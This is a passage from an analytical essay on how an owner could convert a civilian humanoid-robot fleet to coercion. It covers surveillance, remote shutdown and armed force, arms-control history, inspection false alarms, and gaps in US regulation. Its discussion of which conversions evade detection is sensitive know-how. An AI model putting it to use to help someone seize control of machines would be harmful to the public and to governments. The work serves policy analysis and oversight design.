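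Surveillance alone does not make anyone obey. The machines' owner can use it to learn whom to threaten, but he still needs a threat, such as publishing a secret or giving it to an official who can make arrests. Surveillance counts as coercion once people change their behavior because they fear what he knows.

### Withdrawal of services

Switching robots off is the easiest conversion, because a robot needs no skill, battery or suitable location to stop working. In 2022 CNN reported that Russian troops had stolen 27 pieces of farm machinery, worth nearly $5 million, from a John Deere dealer in occupied Melitopol. Someone locked the machines remotely, and they would not start in Chechnya. The lock worked from hundreds of miles away against people determined to use them. CrowdStrike's faulty software update in 2024 disabled far more machines, but it was an accident over which the company had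 very little control.

A robot maker's contracts may give it the right to turn off machines its customers use. Righetti and Boulanin suggest that licences should let developers revoke access, deny software updates and blacklist people who misuse a robot, and note that Boston Dynamics already uses such measures to some extent. This is a sensible safeguard against a buyer who mounts a gun on a robot dog. But it also gets customers used to a maker that can turn off machines they depend on and that decides what counts as misuse.

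The strength of the threat depends on how many customers have no substitute for the robots. Suppose each of the example company's robots does the work of two people over two shifts. The fleet then replaces 200,000 workers, about one for every nine people now working in American warehouses. If the robots were spread over thousands of sites, most customers would cope by using temporary staff and overtime. If a third of them handled food or medicine distribution for one region, shops there could run short within days.

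The threat is strongest on the first day of a shutdown. It weakens as customers rehire people or lease from a competitor, courts order the company to restore the service, and officials look for engineers who can do it without the owner. He would also lose about $100 million a month in lease income, at the invented rate used earlier. He loses none of this if he never carries out the threat, so he would probably make it quietly, to a few people who could not risk finding out whether he meant it.

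Withdrawing service mostly hurts customers, and a government might let them suffer rather than give in. Withdrawal alone is therefore a poor way to take over a state, but it could deter a prosecution or a forced sale. An opportunist would be trying to deter one of these, and he could have the means ready on the day he needed them.

### The example company's fleet

Suppose the example company wants to use its robots for force in the streets of a few cities. Of the 100,000, assume that the maker can reach 90%, that customers leave half of those switched on, that a tenth of these are near the places that matter, and that half of the robots near those places have enough charge. Then:

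100,000 × 0.9 × 0.5 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 2,250 robots.

All four shares are invented. The result is their product, so changing any share by a tenth of its value changes the result by a tenth. The shares that matter most are therefore those that could be furthest, in proportion, from their assumed values. The table shows the result when one share at a time varies over a range that seems plausible.

| Assumption | Value used | Plausible range | Resulting number of robots |
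|---|---|---|---|
| Maker can reach the robot | 90% | 70–100% | 1,750–2,500 |
| Customer leaves it on | 50% | 10–90% | 450–4,050 |
| It is near a place that matters | 10% | 2–50% | 450–11,250 |
| It has enough charge | 50% | 25–90% | 1,125–4,050 |

Location affects the result most. The owner would have 35 robots if every share were at the bottom of its range and 40,500 if every share were at the top, so 2,250 is a rough illustration, not a forecast. The four shares also depend on one another. For example, offices near a parliament might switch off a robot that behaved oddly sooner than a suburban warehouse would.

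A robot's battery limits how far away it can start. Alex walks at just over 1.5 metres a second and its battery lasts a little over two hours, according to 24 Kanal's *Військові гуманоїди виходять із лабораторій*, a Ukrainian report on the Army contest. It could walk about 11 km on one charge. If it had to do an hour's work on arrival, it would have to start within about 5 km, and from that distance it could not get back to its charger afterwards. The 2,250 robots could therefore be used for only one evening, unless somebody recharged them away from their customers' buildings.

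A robot workforce spread across the whole country, which RethinkX counts as an advantage, would be a handicap for an armed force in a capital city because most of the robots would be too far away to help. An owner could reduce this problem beforehand by offering cheap leases near key sites. If 50% of the robots were near those sites, he would have 11,250 there. This would be legal, but the company's customer list would show an unusual concentration of robots around government buildings.

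The share of robots that customers leave switched on depends mostly on how long ago the robots started to misbehave. Suppose that every hour, a fifth of the customers whose robots are still running switch them off. About half, the share used in the calculation, would still be on after three hours. After twelve hours only 7% would be, leaving a force of about 310 robots. News reports and police warnings would lead customers to switch them off faster.

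The calculation also implicitly assumes that every robot can do the job. For armed force and crowd control, this assumption matters more than any in the table. If one robot in ten could do the task without an operator, 225 would remain, and evidence from 2026 suggests the real share is lower. The calculation leaves out communications too. If a government blocked the robots' mobile traffic, a force that depended on remote operators would have almost no usable robots.

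Robots used for surveillance would keep doing their normal work, and one on its charger could probably still record. Without the charging condition, 4,500 robots would be recording near important places if half were left on. The share left on would probably be higher, because customers would have no reason to switch them off. At 90%, the number would be 8,100.

How quickly the owner could withdraw the robots from service depends only on how many the maker can control remotely. Their location and charge don't matter, and a customer who switches one off in protest only helps the owner withdraw service. The company could stop 90,000 robots within hours. The other 10,000 would keep working until they needed a repair, or stop sooner if they have to check in with the company's servers before starting.

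## Whether observers can tell a civilian industry from a military one

A state has warning time only if someone notices a conversion before it is finished. With a robot company, observers must distinguish an honest firm from one whose owner has begun converting it to military use, although both have the same factories, fleets and update channels. Governments have had a similar problem with one another for about a century, over aircraft, rockets, chemicals and nuclear reactors. Their attempts to agree on limits are the best available evidence of when observers can tell the difference.

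### When dual use defeats inspection

In *Dual Use Deception* (2023), Vaynman and Volpe try to explain why states have managed to limit some dual-use weapons and not others. Almost every weapon has a civilian counterpart, so they think calling a technology dual use explains little. They rate each technology on distinguishability (how easily an observer can tell its military uses from its civilian ones) and integration (how widely both the civilian economy and the armed forces use it).

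Whether observers can tell a civilian industry from a military one depends on whether the military and civilian versions look different, whether makers develop them differently, whether users deploy them differently, and how fast one could become the other. A slow conversion is easier to spot because observers have longer to look. Integration depends on how many uses the technology has and how cheap it is, since cheap technology spreads.

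When a weapon is hard to distinguish from its civilian counterpart, inspectors have to get closer to it, perhaps by entering the factory or taking a machine apart. When the technology is also highly integrated, meaning it is used almost everywhere, that closer look reveals things the inspectors did not come to see, which makes states less willing to accept inspection. For example, a foreign team checking that a civilian drone factory makes no armed drones would also learn how the factory could support a war, and might copy its power systems for a competitor at home.

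| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| Few uses | Best prospects for agreement (long-range missiles after 1970) | Possible with intrusive inspections (nuclear technology) |
| Many uses | Possible with spying or restricted inspections (warships, aircraft) | "Dead zone", where agreements mostly fail (cyber weapons, drones since 2006) |

Vaynman and Volpe tested this on 24 kinds of weapon and weapon platform. Some changed over time and are counted more than once, making 29 cases. They wrote a history of each case, rated the weapon or platform high or low on both properties, and looked at whether states had agreed on limits, what monitoring those limits included, and what concerned the negotiators. They also checked their list against every arms control agreement from 1816 to 2010.

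The study rates 23 cases as strong support for its own theory, one as moderate support and five as neutral. The dead zone has five cases: cyber weapons, motor vehicles, drones since 2006, space technology since 1970 and biotechnology since 1953. Only biotechnology has an agreement, the Biological Weapons Convention, which has no means of verification.

Rockets are the most persuasive case because the technology changed while the same two governments were negotiating. In 1964 the United States and the Soviet Union discussed a freeze on ballistic missiles. Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch sites, so the Americans wanted to inspect both, and the Soviets refused. By the early 1970s the missiles were in hardened silos, while space rockets had grown larger and still flew from well-known sites. The Americans stopped asking for inspections, and the two sides agreed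 on limits.

A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. The United States and the Soviet Union tried to negotiate a ban on anti-satellite weapons three times between 1978 and 1989 and failed each time. The Soviets wanted the list of banned weapons to include the American Space Shuttle. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that nobody could verify a comprehensive ban, and that information disclosed during inspections could create an unacceptable risk.

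The test is weaker than the 23 supporting cases out of 29 suggest. Vaynman and Volpe devised the theory and also rated the cases, knowing how each had turned out. They count motor vehicles as strong support, but their table of results lists no failed talks on vehicles, as it does for drones, cyber weapons and space, so states may have seen no reason to negotiate. They also exclude production technologies, mainly because arms control is about weapons, and add that including them would have tilted the results in their favour. A trial rating in their online appendix places industrial manufacturing in the dead zone, where a robot factory would presumably fall too.

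The theory is about states bargaining with other states. A government watching a company on its own territory is in a better position, because it can pass a law and send inspectors without anyone's agreement, and what they learn goes to its own officials, not to a rival army. High integration is therefore less of a problem for it. But low distinguishability is as much of a problem at home as abroad, because inspections don't help if inspectors cannot tell a guard robot from a warehouse robot.

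Companies can also restrict inspection for their own reasons. During the talks on the 1993 Chemical Weapons Convention, chemical firms pressed for limits on inspections to protect their trade secrets. A robot firm could make the same argument, and so could customers whose premises its robots film.

### Drones, and where humanoids would fall

Drones became hard to monitor without anyone planning it. Vaynman and Volpe rate civilian and military drones as easy to tell apart up to 2006, a period when there were almost no civilian ones. The American Predator needed forward bases and data links that hobbyists did not have. In 2006 the US aviation regulator issued its first commercial drone licence, and civilian and military designs began to resemble each other. That year American agencies also adapted the Predator for domestic surveillance and disaster relief by removing its weapons and advanced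 sensors.

States agreed in 1987 to restrict exports of drones that could carry 500 kg over 300 km. By 2012 only 7% of drone systems were large enough for those controls to apply. States considered new limits on drones but agreed on none.

Vaynman and Volpe did not rate robots, so the ratings below apply their scheme to the humanoids of late 2026. These ratings differ so much between kinds of coercion that a single rating for humanoids would be misleading.

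| Attribute | Armed force | Surveillance or withdrawal of services |
|---|---|---|
| Physical characteristics | Different, because of weapons, armour and larger batteries | Identical |
| Development | Partly shared | Shared |
| Deployment | Different, since armed robots train and gather away from customers | Identical |
| Conversion speed | Slow | Fast |
| Distinguishability | High for now | Low |

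An armed humanoid is easy to recognise today mainly because civilian models are poorly suited to combat. If a future model could use an ordinary rifle, the physical difference would disappear, and the rating for how easily observers can tell the two apart would fall. Conversion for crowd control would be harder to detect than arming today's humanoids but easier to detect than arming that future model, because the robots might need no new parts but someone would have to move them out of customers' buildings.

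Integration of humanoid robots is still low, since most civilian ones work in research, entertainment and reception, and armies are only testing theirs. If the makers' plans succeed, humanoids will become common in both civilian and military settings and could follow drones into the dead zone. Governments could more easily agree on rules for inspecting them before that happens, but the fleets are still too small for most governments to see much reason to try.

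For technologies in the dead zone, Vaynman and Volpe suggest that states regulate what others do with a technology rather than what they own. They concede that a state can then respond only after the damage is done. That may be tolerable between countries that would survive to retaliate, but it is much less acceptable against an owner who is trying to make retaliation impossible, and the first visible misuse of a fleet might be the coercion itself.

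### German aircraft under inspection

The closest historical test is German aviation after the First World War. The 1919 Treaty of Versailles barred Germany from having a military or naval air force. It also banned Germany from making or importing any aircraft for six months and made it surrender its military aircraft, engines and weapons. The State Department's *Section III.—Air clauses (Art. 198 to 202)* prints the text with notes on what followed. The Allies sent inspectors and extended the ban on building aircraft until May 1922.

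At first, inspectors could find almost no difference between German civilian and military aircraft. By the end of March 1921 they had approved 135 aircraft as civilian, and 122 of those were former military machines, according to *Zulassung und Kennzeichnung der deutschen Zivilflugzeuge 1914-1934* (Vocke, 1981), a history of German civil aircraft registration. Airlines carried passengers and mail in old reconnaissance planes because they had few other aircraft.

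Vocke describes German firms that parked approved aircraft in front of the hangars and hid newer ones next door, kept spare engines behind false walls and forged serial numbers. The inspectors still found a great deal. In February 1922 they listed 190 aircraft that German firms had built since January 1920 or were still building, despite the ban. About 100 were Junkers F 13s, small metal airliners. The makers replied that the Allies had approved these types as civilian. Under a compromise, Germany was to hand over a quarter of the aircraft and get the others back when the ban ended. By then many of the F 13s were already abroad.

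Some of this was preparation for war, but much of it was not. Vocke mentions enthusiasts, dismissed pilots with no other trade, and airlines that could not keep flying on the spare parts the Allies allowed. An inspector who found a hidden engine could tell that someone had broken the rules, but not whether they were preparing for war.

Factories were even harder to classify. After the First World War, Germany had about 7,000 that might make arms, and many of their machines could make either civilian or military goods. Vaynman and Volpe, drawing on the historian Richard Shuster, describe how inspectors tried to separate general machinery from machinery for war, and how the firm Rhein-Metall made artillery under the guise of railway work. Inspectors left most of the machine tools in place and made repeated unannounced visits, which Germany accepted only because it had lost the war.

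### A line drawn by performance

In 1922 the Allies classed an aeroplane as military if it could reach 4,000 metres, fly at 170 km/h, carry more than 600 kg or fly without a pilot, according to *German Air Traffic*, a report in New Zealand's Evening Post that July. Firms had to declare their factories and submit each design before building it, and the German authorities had to register every aircraft, pilot and student pilot.

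A limit on speed or load is easier to check than an owner's intentions, but it also catches machines that nobody meant to use in war. In September 1920 the Zeppelin works at Staaken finished a four-engined metal airliner that could carry 12 to 18 passengers at over 200 km/h, when the best fighters were hardly faster. The Allies had it scrapped in November 1922. It may well have been convertible into a bomber, but it was also one of the most advanced airliners of its time.

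German makers objected that no sharp line existed between civilian and military aircraft. Felix Kasinger, director of their association, said that limits on engine power made aircraft dangerous, because a pilot needs about a third of the power in reserve for bad weather. *German Aircraft*, another Evening Post report from July 1922, reprints his comments from a London newspaper. Kasinger was defending his members' sales, but his point about reserve power is sound, and the same reserve would help an aircraft lift bombs.

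The rules also applied only in Germany, and German firms built aircraft abroad: Junkers in Russia and Sweden, Dornier in Switzerland and Italy, and Heinkel in Sweden. Vocke writes that the German government gave firms financial incentives to move production abroad so that they would keep up with the technology. According to the Evening Post, Laurent Eynac, the French minister responsible for aviation, admitted that foreign production was a delicate point. He also believed that Germany could soon build between 5,000 and 20,000 commercial aeroplanes. Germany built far fewer in the 1920s, so he greatly overestimated its latent military capacity despite having inspectors in the country.

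Allied officials visited the factories and saw new designs before anyone built them. Vocke is astonished by how little the Allies did with what they learned. He does not explain why, but by the middle of the decade their governments were more interested in a settlement with Germany than in its airliners.

That settlement ended the limits in May 1926. Only armed and armoured aircraft remained illegal, according to THF Berlin's history of Tempelhof airport. Germany confirmed that it would have no air force. Over six years, no more than 36 soldiers and sailors and 50 police officers could hold pilots' licences, and Germany had to keep lists of factories, engines and pilots for the League of Nations. The Allied committee that had enforced the limits dissolved on 1 September, a week before Germany joined the League.

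### Airlines and flying clubs as a reserve

The 1926 agreement covered serving soldiers who could fly but not civilian pilots who might later become soldiers, and Germany had several ways of training such civilians.

Germany's airlines merged into Lufthansa in 1926. Ernst Brandenburg, a former major whom the army trusted, was the official in charge of civil aviation. Vocke writes that the army supported civil aviation in many ways until 1932. A state-backed school for airline pilots also trained men for the army. When Hitler's government set up an air ministry in 1933, Erhard Milch left his post as a Lufthansa director to help run it.

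Gliders needed no engines, so limits on engine power did not affect them. The military history blog Weapons and Warfare describes gliding courses under Kurt Student, an army officer who later commanded Germany's parachute troops, and an air sports association that grew to 50,000 members in nine years. Most members were probably young people who liked flying. A glider pilot's skills are useful to an air force, but the pilot still needs long training in powered aircraft.

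German pilots could not learn air combat in an airline or a gliding club, so the army secretly ran a fighter school at Lipetsk in the Soviet Union from the mid-1920s until 1933. Civil aviation openly kept factories, designers and many pilots employed, and the army hid only the parts that had no civilian explanation. A similar mix of open and covert build-up seems more plausible for a robot firm than either alone, and observers could still discover the hidden part by the usual means.

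Some aircraft served both civilian and military purposes. The Junkers Ju 52, a three-engined airliner that Lufthansa flew from 1932, was the first bomber of many German squadrons. The Heinkel 111's designers had a bomber in mind, but the government first presented the plane to the public as a fast airliner.

Vaynman and Volpe rate aeroplanes as highly distinguishable for the whole period since 1903, mainly because fighters and other combat aircraft have no civilian equivalent. They acknowledge that military and civilian transports can share an airframe. That exception mattered greatly in interwar Germany, because early bombers were closer to transports than to fighters. A rating of "low" would have been defensible for large aircraft between the wars.

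### Airliners at the Disarmament Conference

Other countries had their own airlines, which became a serious obstacle when about sixty states met in Geneva in February 1932 to negotiate general disarmament. A commission had spent several years preparing for the conference, partly by studying how to separate civil from military aviation. It used the rules for Germany as one basis, according to the State Department's *Aerial navigation (Art. 313 to 320)*.

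Many delegates wanted to abolish bombers or even all military aircraft. But a state with a large airline would then have the strongest bombing force in Europe. Stanley Baldwin, a leading member of the British government, told the House of Commons in November 1932 that he would like to abolish air forces, but that civil aviation would still contain potential bombers.

The proposals for dealing with this went well beyond inspection. At the start of the conference, France suggested that an international regime should run civil air transport and that states should place their bombers at the League's disposal. In July 1932 the conference resolved that civil aircraft above certain limits would come under international rules to prevent their misuse, except in regions where that would be unsuitable. A British draft treaty of March 1933 would have capped the largest air forces at 500 aircraft each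 and made their complete abolition depend on effective supervision of civil aviation.

International control had an advantage over the limits of 1922 because it did not depend on telling a bomber from an airliner. If no single government commanded the airliners, what they could carry mattered less. But governments would have had to hand over a growing industry, and most did not trust the League to run it. The United States had little to gain, since it had a large domestic network and no neighbour likely to bomb it. Germany, which had no lawful air force and one of Europe's largest airlines, opposed tight restrictions on civil flying. Britain weakened its case by wanting to keep the right to bomb in what it called outlying regions.

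Delegates also disagreed about how dangerous a converted airliner would be. Sceptics pointed out that it lacked bomb racks, sights, guns and a trained crew. Others replied that a slow bomber is good enough against a city that cannot defend itself. The later record of the Ju 52 supported both views. The aircraft bombed Spanish towns in 1936, when there was little to stop it, and the German air force replaced it with purpose-built bombers soon afterwards. A converted civilian machine can be useful for a short time against an unprepared opponent, and someone planning a coup would want that kind of opponent.

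Germany left the conference in October 1933, and the talks faded out the following year without a treaty. By then the German government was already building an air force.

### What other governments knew

Germany announced on 9 March 1935 that its air force had existed since 1 March. Few informed people abroad can have been surprised. Allied inspectors had listed violations in 1922. In December 1926 the *Manchester Guardian* reported on the German army's dealings with the Soviet Union, including a Junkers factory there, and the former chancellor Philipp Scheidemann denounced them in the German parliament. In 1929 the weekly *Die Weltbühne* described secret military work inside civil aviation. In 1931 a court convicted its editor, Carl von Ossietzky, and the article's author of betraying military secrets, which more or less confirmed the story.

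Foreign governments knew that Germany was converting civilian industry to build an air force, but they knew less about the scale. In November 1934, more than three months before Germany announced the air force, Stanley Baldwin told the Commons that it was not half as strong as Britain's. The following May he admitted that he had been wrong about how fast it would grow. Because observers had misjudged the speed of the conversion, they had less warning time than they thought.

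On balance, Germany was able to build an illegal air force more because other governments lacked the will to stop it than because they failed to detect it. In May 1921 the Allies threatened to occupy the Ruhr, Germany's main industrial region, unless it accepted a list of demands that included their definitions of civil aircraft. Germany accepted within days. The Allies' will to act had weakened well before 1935, when Britain, France and Italy protested against German rearmament. In June of that year, Britain signed an agreement that allowed Germany a larger navy. Better intelligence might have strengthened those who wanted a firmer response, but the governments that knew about the air force did not try to remove it.

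The Allies may not have been foolish in 1926, when Germany was a democracy with no significant air force and inspections caused resentment. But they failed to allow for a change of control. When Hitler came to power in 1933, his government took over an airline, a group of aircraft firms and thousands of trained flyers that earlier governments had supported partly for ordinary commercial reasons. The industry was still small, and public money funded most of its later growth, but the new government did not have to start from nothing. A robot firm could similarly change hands after an inspection had correctly cleared its founder.

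Foreign governments could not arrest the people who ran the German air ministry without going to war. A government that discovers a military conversion at a private company in its own country can send the police, so it needs less resolve to act.

### The arithmetic of false alarms

A government watching an industry has to decide which of many firms to worry about. Suppose that 500 companies make or operate robots and that exactly one of them is converting. A yearly check flags a converting firm 90% of the time and wrongly flags an honest firm 5% of the time. These figures are invented, and the check is probably better than anything that exists. Then:

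expected number of firms flagged = 1 × 0.9 + 499 × 0.05 ≈ 26

chance that a flagged firm is the converter = 0.9 ÷ 25.85 ≈ 3.5%

Although the check is right about 95% of the time, more than 96 of every 100 firms it flags would be honest, because honest firms far outnumber dishonest ones.

Three changes would help, and the table shows how much each is worth.

| Check | Firms flagged on average | Chance that a flagged firm is the converter | Chance that the converter is flagged |
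|---|---|---|---|
| One check of 500 firms | 25.9 | 3.5% | 90% |
| False alarms cut from 5% to 1% | 5.9 | 15% | 90% |
| A second, independent check of flagged firms | 2.1 | 39% | 81% |
| One check of only the ten largest firms | 1.4 | 67% | 90%, if it is among the ten |

A second check works well only if its errors can differ from those of the first. A firm with a lawful defence contract might buy explosives and hire weapons engineers, and so fail both checks for the same innocent reason. If observers flag only firms that fail both checks, they will also miss some real converters that the first check alone would have caught.

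Inspecting only the largest firms is the simplest and most effective change. A conversion that could threaten a state needs many machines or a large factory, and few companies have either. Five makers already ship most of the world's humanoid robots. Inspectors would miss small firms, but these firms could do less harm, unless a few hundred machines in the right place were enough to threaten a state.

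Inspecting the flagged firms also takes time. If one team of inspectors spent two weeks on each of the 26 firms, in random order, it would finish in a year. The example company's two factory conversions, for a force of 10,000 machines, took three and a half months and ten months. If the converting firm is on the list and inspections start when the conversion does, the team would have a 27% chance of reaching it in time in the faster case and an 81% chance in the slower one. If a fleet conversion takes only days, the list helps only if the inspectors have already worked through it.

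The calculation also assumes that there is a converter, which makes a flag look more informative than it may be. If a converter appeared only once in a hundred years, about 25 firms would be flagged in a typical year, all of them honest. A flagged firm would have about a 1 in 2,800 chance of being a converter. After twenty years of investigating innocent companies, officials would probably stop looking hard, and the companies would be lobbying to end the checks.

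How a government treats a flagged firm therefore matters as much as how it chooses one. If a flag leads to a visit and some questions, 25 mistakes a year are a nuisance, but if it halts production, they could damage the industry more than catching the rare converter would justify. The Allies could accept scrapping a promising airliner because the loss fell on Germany. If a government made the same mistake with its own robot makers, its country would lose jobs, tax revenue and customers to foreign competitors.

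## What existing rules watch for and what they miss

Governments collect a lot of information about robot and drone makers, mostly to keep out foreign equipment, control exports or license weapons. A founder who builds unarmed robots domestically for domestic customers does none of the things these rules cover, so the firm should trigger few of them even if it has a large latent military capacity. The rules below are mainly American because the example company is American.

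### The Pentagon's list

Section 1260H of the 2021 defence act requires the Pentagon to publish an annual list of "Chinese military companies" that operate in the United States. The list released on 8 June 2026 added Unitree and had 188 names, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pentagon publishes annual list of companies working in US aiding Chinese military*. *Department of War Updates Section 1260H Chinese Military Companies List* (Kobes, Townsend and colleagues, 2026) explains that a company qualifies if certain Chinese military, security or government bodies own it, control it or have ties to it, or if it contributes to military-civil fusion.

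The military-civil fusion test comes close to a test of latent capacity, because a company can meet it without selling a weapon. The only reason the Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) gives for listing the drone maker Autel Robotics is that it accepted state help as a "little giant", a status Unitree also holds. But the test depends on ties to the Chinese state, so an American firm with the same factories and no such ties could not meet it, however large it became.

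The list mainly binds the Pentagon and its contractors. Since 30 June 2026 the Pentagon may not buy directly from listed firms, and from 30 June 2027 it may not buy goods that contain their products. Kobes and colleagues write that American exporters must treat a listing as a warning and check whether the firm is a military user before sending it controlled goods. Listed firms can still sell to everyone else. The Wire China (2026) notes that American universities, police departments and the US military have regularly bought Unitree's robots. The list has no direct legal force in the EU, according to Dr. Web's *Unitree auf US-Militärliste* (2026).

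Courts have faulted the Pentagon's reasoning. In August 2026 a federal appeals court partly reopened a drone maker's challenge because the Pentagon had given no public rationale, according to Law360's *Drone-Maker Gets Partial Do-Over In Chinese Gov't Ties Suit*. In November the Pentagon removed WuXi AppTec, a drug-services company, from its list under a court order. The judge found that officials had confused the share of a fund's portfolio invested in WuXi with the share of WuXi the fund owned, according to *The Pentagon Mistook a Fund's Portfolio for a Company's Owner* (2026), from the small blog Bureaucracy Times. If officials can misread a shareholding, they will find it harder to judge what a founder might do in a crisis. A domestic robot maker placed on a similar list would sue, and might win.

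### The bar on foreign-made robots

The Federal Communications Commission (FCC) must authorise almost every product that emits radio signals before anyone can sell it in the United States. Equipment on its Covered List cannot get a new authorisation. On 28 July 2026 the FCC (2026) added all foreign-produced "advanced robotic devices" to that list. These are machines that move on the ground, weigh more than 4.4 pounds (2 kg) and have sensors, a network connection and control software. The definition covers humanoids, robot dogs and robot vacuum cleaners. It leaves out drones and fixed industrial arms, but foreign-made drones have had their own entry on the list since December 2025.

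The dangers cited to justify the rule resemble fleet conversion. A committee of government agencies warned that hostile actors could use the robots to spy on Americans or "remotely commandeer" them. It cited a case in which somebody gained remote access to thousands of foreign-made robots in American homes, reportedly as many as 7,000, according to National Law Review's *FCC Adds Foreign-Produced Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. Gaining access to robots is much easier than directing them together, but the case shows that one person can reach a large fleet. *Did the FCC Just Ban Foreign Robots*, Alden's commentary for an American think tank that supports the rule, lists the dangers as stolen data, withheld updates, remote deactivation and physical attacks, all of which an American maker could also inflict on its own customers.

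However, the rule identifies equipment "by place of production, not by entity", in the FCC's words. It therefore covers American firms that build robots abroad, while foreign-owned firms can avoid it by building in the United States. A robot counts as foreign-produced unless its maker builds it in the United States and more than 65% of the cost of its components is domestic, according to Steptoe's *FCC Adds Advanced Robotic Devices to the Covered List*. The threshold rises to 75% in 2029.

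The example company could therefore fall under the rule despite being American. If each robot's parts cost $20,000 (an invented figure), the foreign parts would have to cost less than $7,000 now, and $5,000 from 2029, for the company to stay outside the rule. Chinese magnets, motors and sensors could easily cost more than that. Some lawyers think that an exception for off-the-shelf commercial products removes the component test, but Alden disagrees and wants the FCC to settle the question.

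A maker that fails the test can ask the Department of War for a "conditional approval". Steptoe lists what it must disclose:

- every owner of 5% or more, the directors and the senior executives
- a full list of components with their countries of origin
- who is responsible for software updates
- its plans for American factories, with spending and staff numbers

Approved makers also report on their progress every quarter, according to Cooley (2026). This is probably the closest look any American agency takes at an ordinary robot maker. By late October, seven robot makers had approvals, four of them American, going by Steptoe's *FCC Announces Further Covered List Conditional Approvals* (2026).

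Officials review these applications for foreign influence and fragile supply chains. The applications show who controls the update channel, but not what a domestic owner could order the robots to do. A firm also no longer needs approval once its domestic share of parts passes 65%, so the disclosure ends when it would be most useful. By then the firm depends less on foreign suppliers, who might otherwise refuse to help a hostile owner.

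The FCC's restrictions barely affect existing models, which can still be imported, sold and used, according to the agency's fact sheet. Unitree can therefore still sell its G1 humanoid in the United States. Until at least January 2029, makers of these models may send out updates that fix security flaws or keep the robots working. An update that taught a warehouse robot to guard a gate would presumably not be allowed, but this legal limit would not stop the update from reaching the robot. Domestic makers have no equivalent limit.

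A research exception also lets a company or laboratory import up to 4,000 units of each new model for testing and development. That is nearly three-quarters of the number of humanoids Unitree delivered to end customers in 2025. The FCC has proposed cutting the limit to 40, according to Alden.

Another FCC proposal concerns "military-grade" drones. FDD (2026), the think tank that published the memo on China's robot dogs, asked the FCC to define the term by what a drone can do, much as the Allies defined military aircraft by speed and load in 1922. Such a rule could apply to a domestic maker. But FDD argues for stricter scrutiny of drones that combine military-grade capabilities with foreign ties, so even this proposal would not affect the example company.

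### Export controls

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among 42 states, including Russia but not China, on which weapons and dual-use goods need an export licence. Its main controls cover civilian drones that can fly out of their operator's sight for at least an hour, or for 30 minutes to an hour if they can also stay stable in gusts of 46.3 km/h. The entry for robots is much narrower, covering only those designed for places with explosive munitions, hardened against intense radiation, or able to work above 30,000 metres. A humanoid robot that stacks boxes or has learned to patrol a street would meet none of these conditions.

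EU Regulation 2021/821 puts the same entries into European law. Its Article 4 also lets authorities require a licence for unlisted goods going to a military user in a country under an arms embargo. American rules are similar but add restrictions on military users in China and some other countries. China requires export licences for certain drone parts, and since September 2024 its exporters may not sell any civilian drone abroad if they know the buyer will use it for military purposes.

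All these rules bind exporters, and customs and licensing officials learn where the goods go. A company that leases its robots at home exports no robots. It could still come under American rules if it showed controlled technology to a foreign engineer, which counts as an export even inside the United States. Officials would then learn something about the engineer's nationality and the technology, but nothing about the company's fleet.

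### Weapons and armed machines

Weapons rules apply to domestic firms directly. Anyone who manufactures items on the US Munitions List as a business must register with the State Department, even if they make only one item and never export. The list includes ground vehicles designed as firing platforms, so an armed humanoid would probably belong on it. Registrants must name their owners and senior officers and report later changes. But the State Department does not publish the register, and firms that make items only for research or experiments are exempt. Firms also need federal licences to make firearms or explosives, and inspectors must visit explosives licensees at least once every three years.

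The rules are useful even against an owner who plans to attack the state and is unlikely to register, because they also bind the people he would buy from. Explosives makers may sell only to holders of a licence or permit, so he would have to find a supplier willing to break the law, steal the explosives or make them himself. Each of these would be a small covert build-up, with the usual risk of exposure.

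Section 363 of the Federal Aviation Administration's 2018 reauthorisation act bans anyone from operating a civilian drone that carries a dangerous weapon without the agency's permission. The ban applies to flying the drone, so someone could stockpile armed drones without breaking it, and it does not cover ground robots. The fine of up to $25,000 per violation would not deter anyone trying to take over a country.

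Some states go further. In North Carolina, merely possessing a drone with a weapon attached is a serious crime, and Nevada, Oregon and Wisconsin also have laws against armed drones. In 2023, Massachusetts legislators proposed a ban on making, selling or using robots with mounted weapons, with exceptions for the military and its contractors. Boston Dynamics supported the bill, but it did not pass in that session. A California law restricts buyers rather than manufacturers by requiring police forces to get approval from an elected body before they acquire military equipment, including ground robots.

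Many states also forbid private groups to organise as military units. Legislators wrote these laws for people who drill with firearms, so the wording does not cover a hundred thousand leased machines that move boxes.

### Competition law and financial disclosure

Competition authorities and investors are the only outsiders with a reason to care about the size of a domestic firm, but being large is legal. To win a monopoly case under section 2 of the Sherman Act, the American government must show that a company has monopoly power and that it gained or kept that power by excluding rivals, so a company that grew by making better robots has a good defence.

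Companies must notify the authorities before large mergers and usually wait 30 days. The example company would have to do so if it bought a major magnet maker, but not if it built its own magnet plant. Officials reviewing a merger see confidential company plans that no other outsider sees. They check these plans for signs of higher prices and less choice, although they would be free to pass a concern to another agency.

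Companies listed on a stock exchange publish much more than unlisted ones. They report revenue, factories, major risks and the holdings of large shareholders, and anyone who buys more than 5% of the voting shares must disclose it. If the example company were listed, the public would know about its fleet, its output and its founder's share of the votes. This is why the dispute over control of Tesla's robots happened in public.

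A private company such as Figure files almost none of this. Disclosure rules also depend on what matters to investors, and Unitree's prospectus showed how much a firm can leave out about the military. American companies may keep classified information out of their filings, so a defence contract would make those filings less complete.

### The example company under each rule

The table shows which American rules apply to the example company now and which would apply if the owner began either kind of conversion, assuming he follows all reporting rules.

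| Rule | Today | Switches a factory to armed humanoids | Turns its fleet to surveillance or withdrawal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pentagon list | No | No | No |
| FCC bar | Only new models with too many foreign parts | Only if it markets the new model | No |
| Export controls | Only if it exports | Only if it exports | No |
| Arms registration | No | Yes | No |
| Ban on flying armed drones | No | No | No |
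| Merger notification | Only if it buys a large firm | Only if it buys a large firm | No |
| Financial disclosure, if listed | Yes, its size and ownership | Probably, but late | Probably too late |

The hypothesis holds almost completely for a fleet conversion without weapons. No rule in the table would give officials advance notice that an owner planned to spy through his robots or switch them off. Once he acted, he would be breaking his leases and could be guilty of extortion or illegal recording. Police can use the laws against those crimes to investigate a plan if somebody reports it, but those laws do not require anyone to look for one.

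It holds less well for armed robots. Arms registration and explosives licences apply to domestic firms well before a force is ready, and they do not require proof of the owner's intent. The FCC's bar is also a partial exception, because it can affect an American company through its suppliers.

These gaps are understandable. Legislators have already seen worrying cases involving foreign suppliers, but no domestic robot maker has tried to coerce a government. A rule triggered by latent capacity alone would also apply to every successful robot company. The gaps matter little now because domestic fleets are tiny, but they would matter much more if a company like the example company existed.

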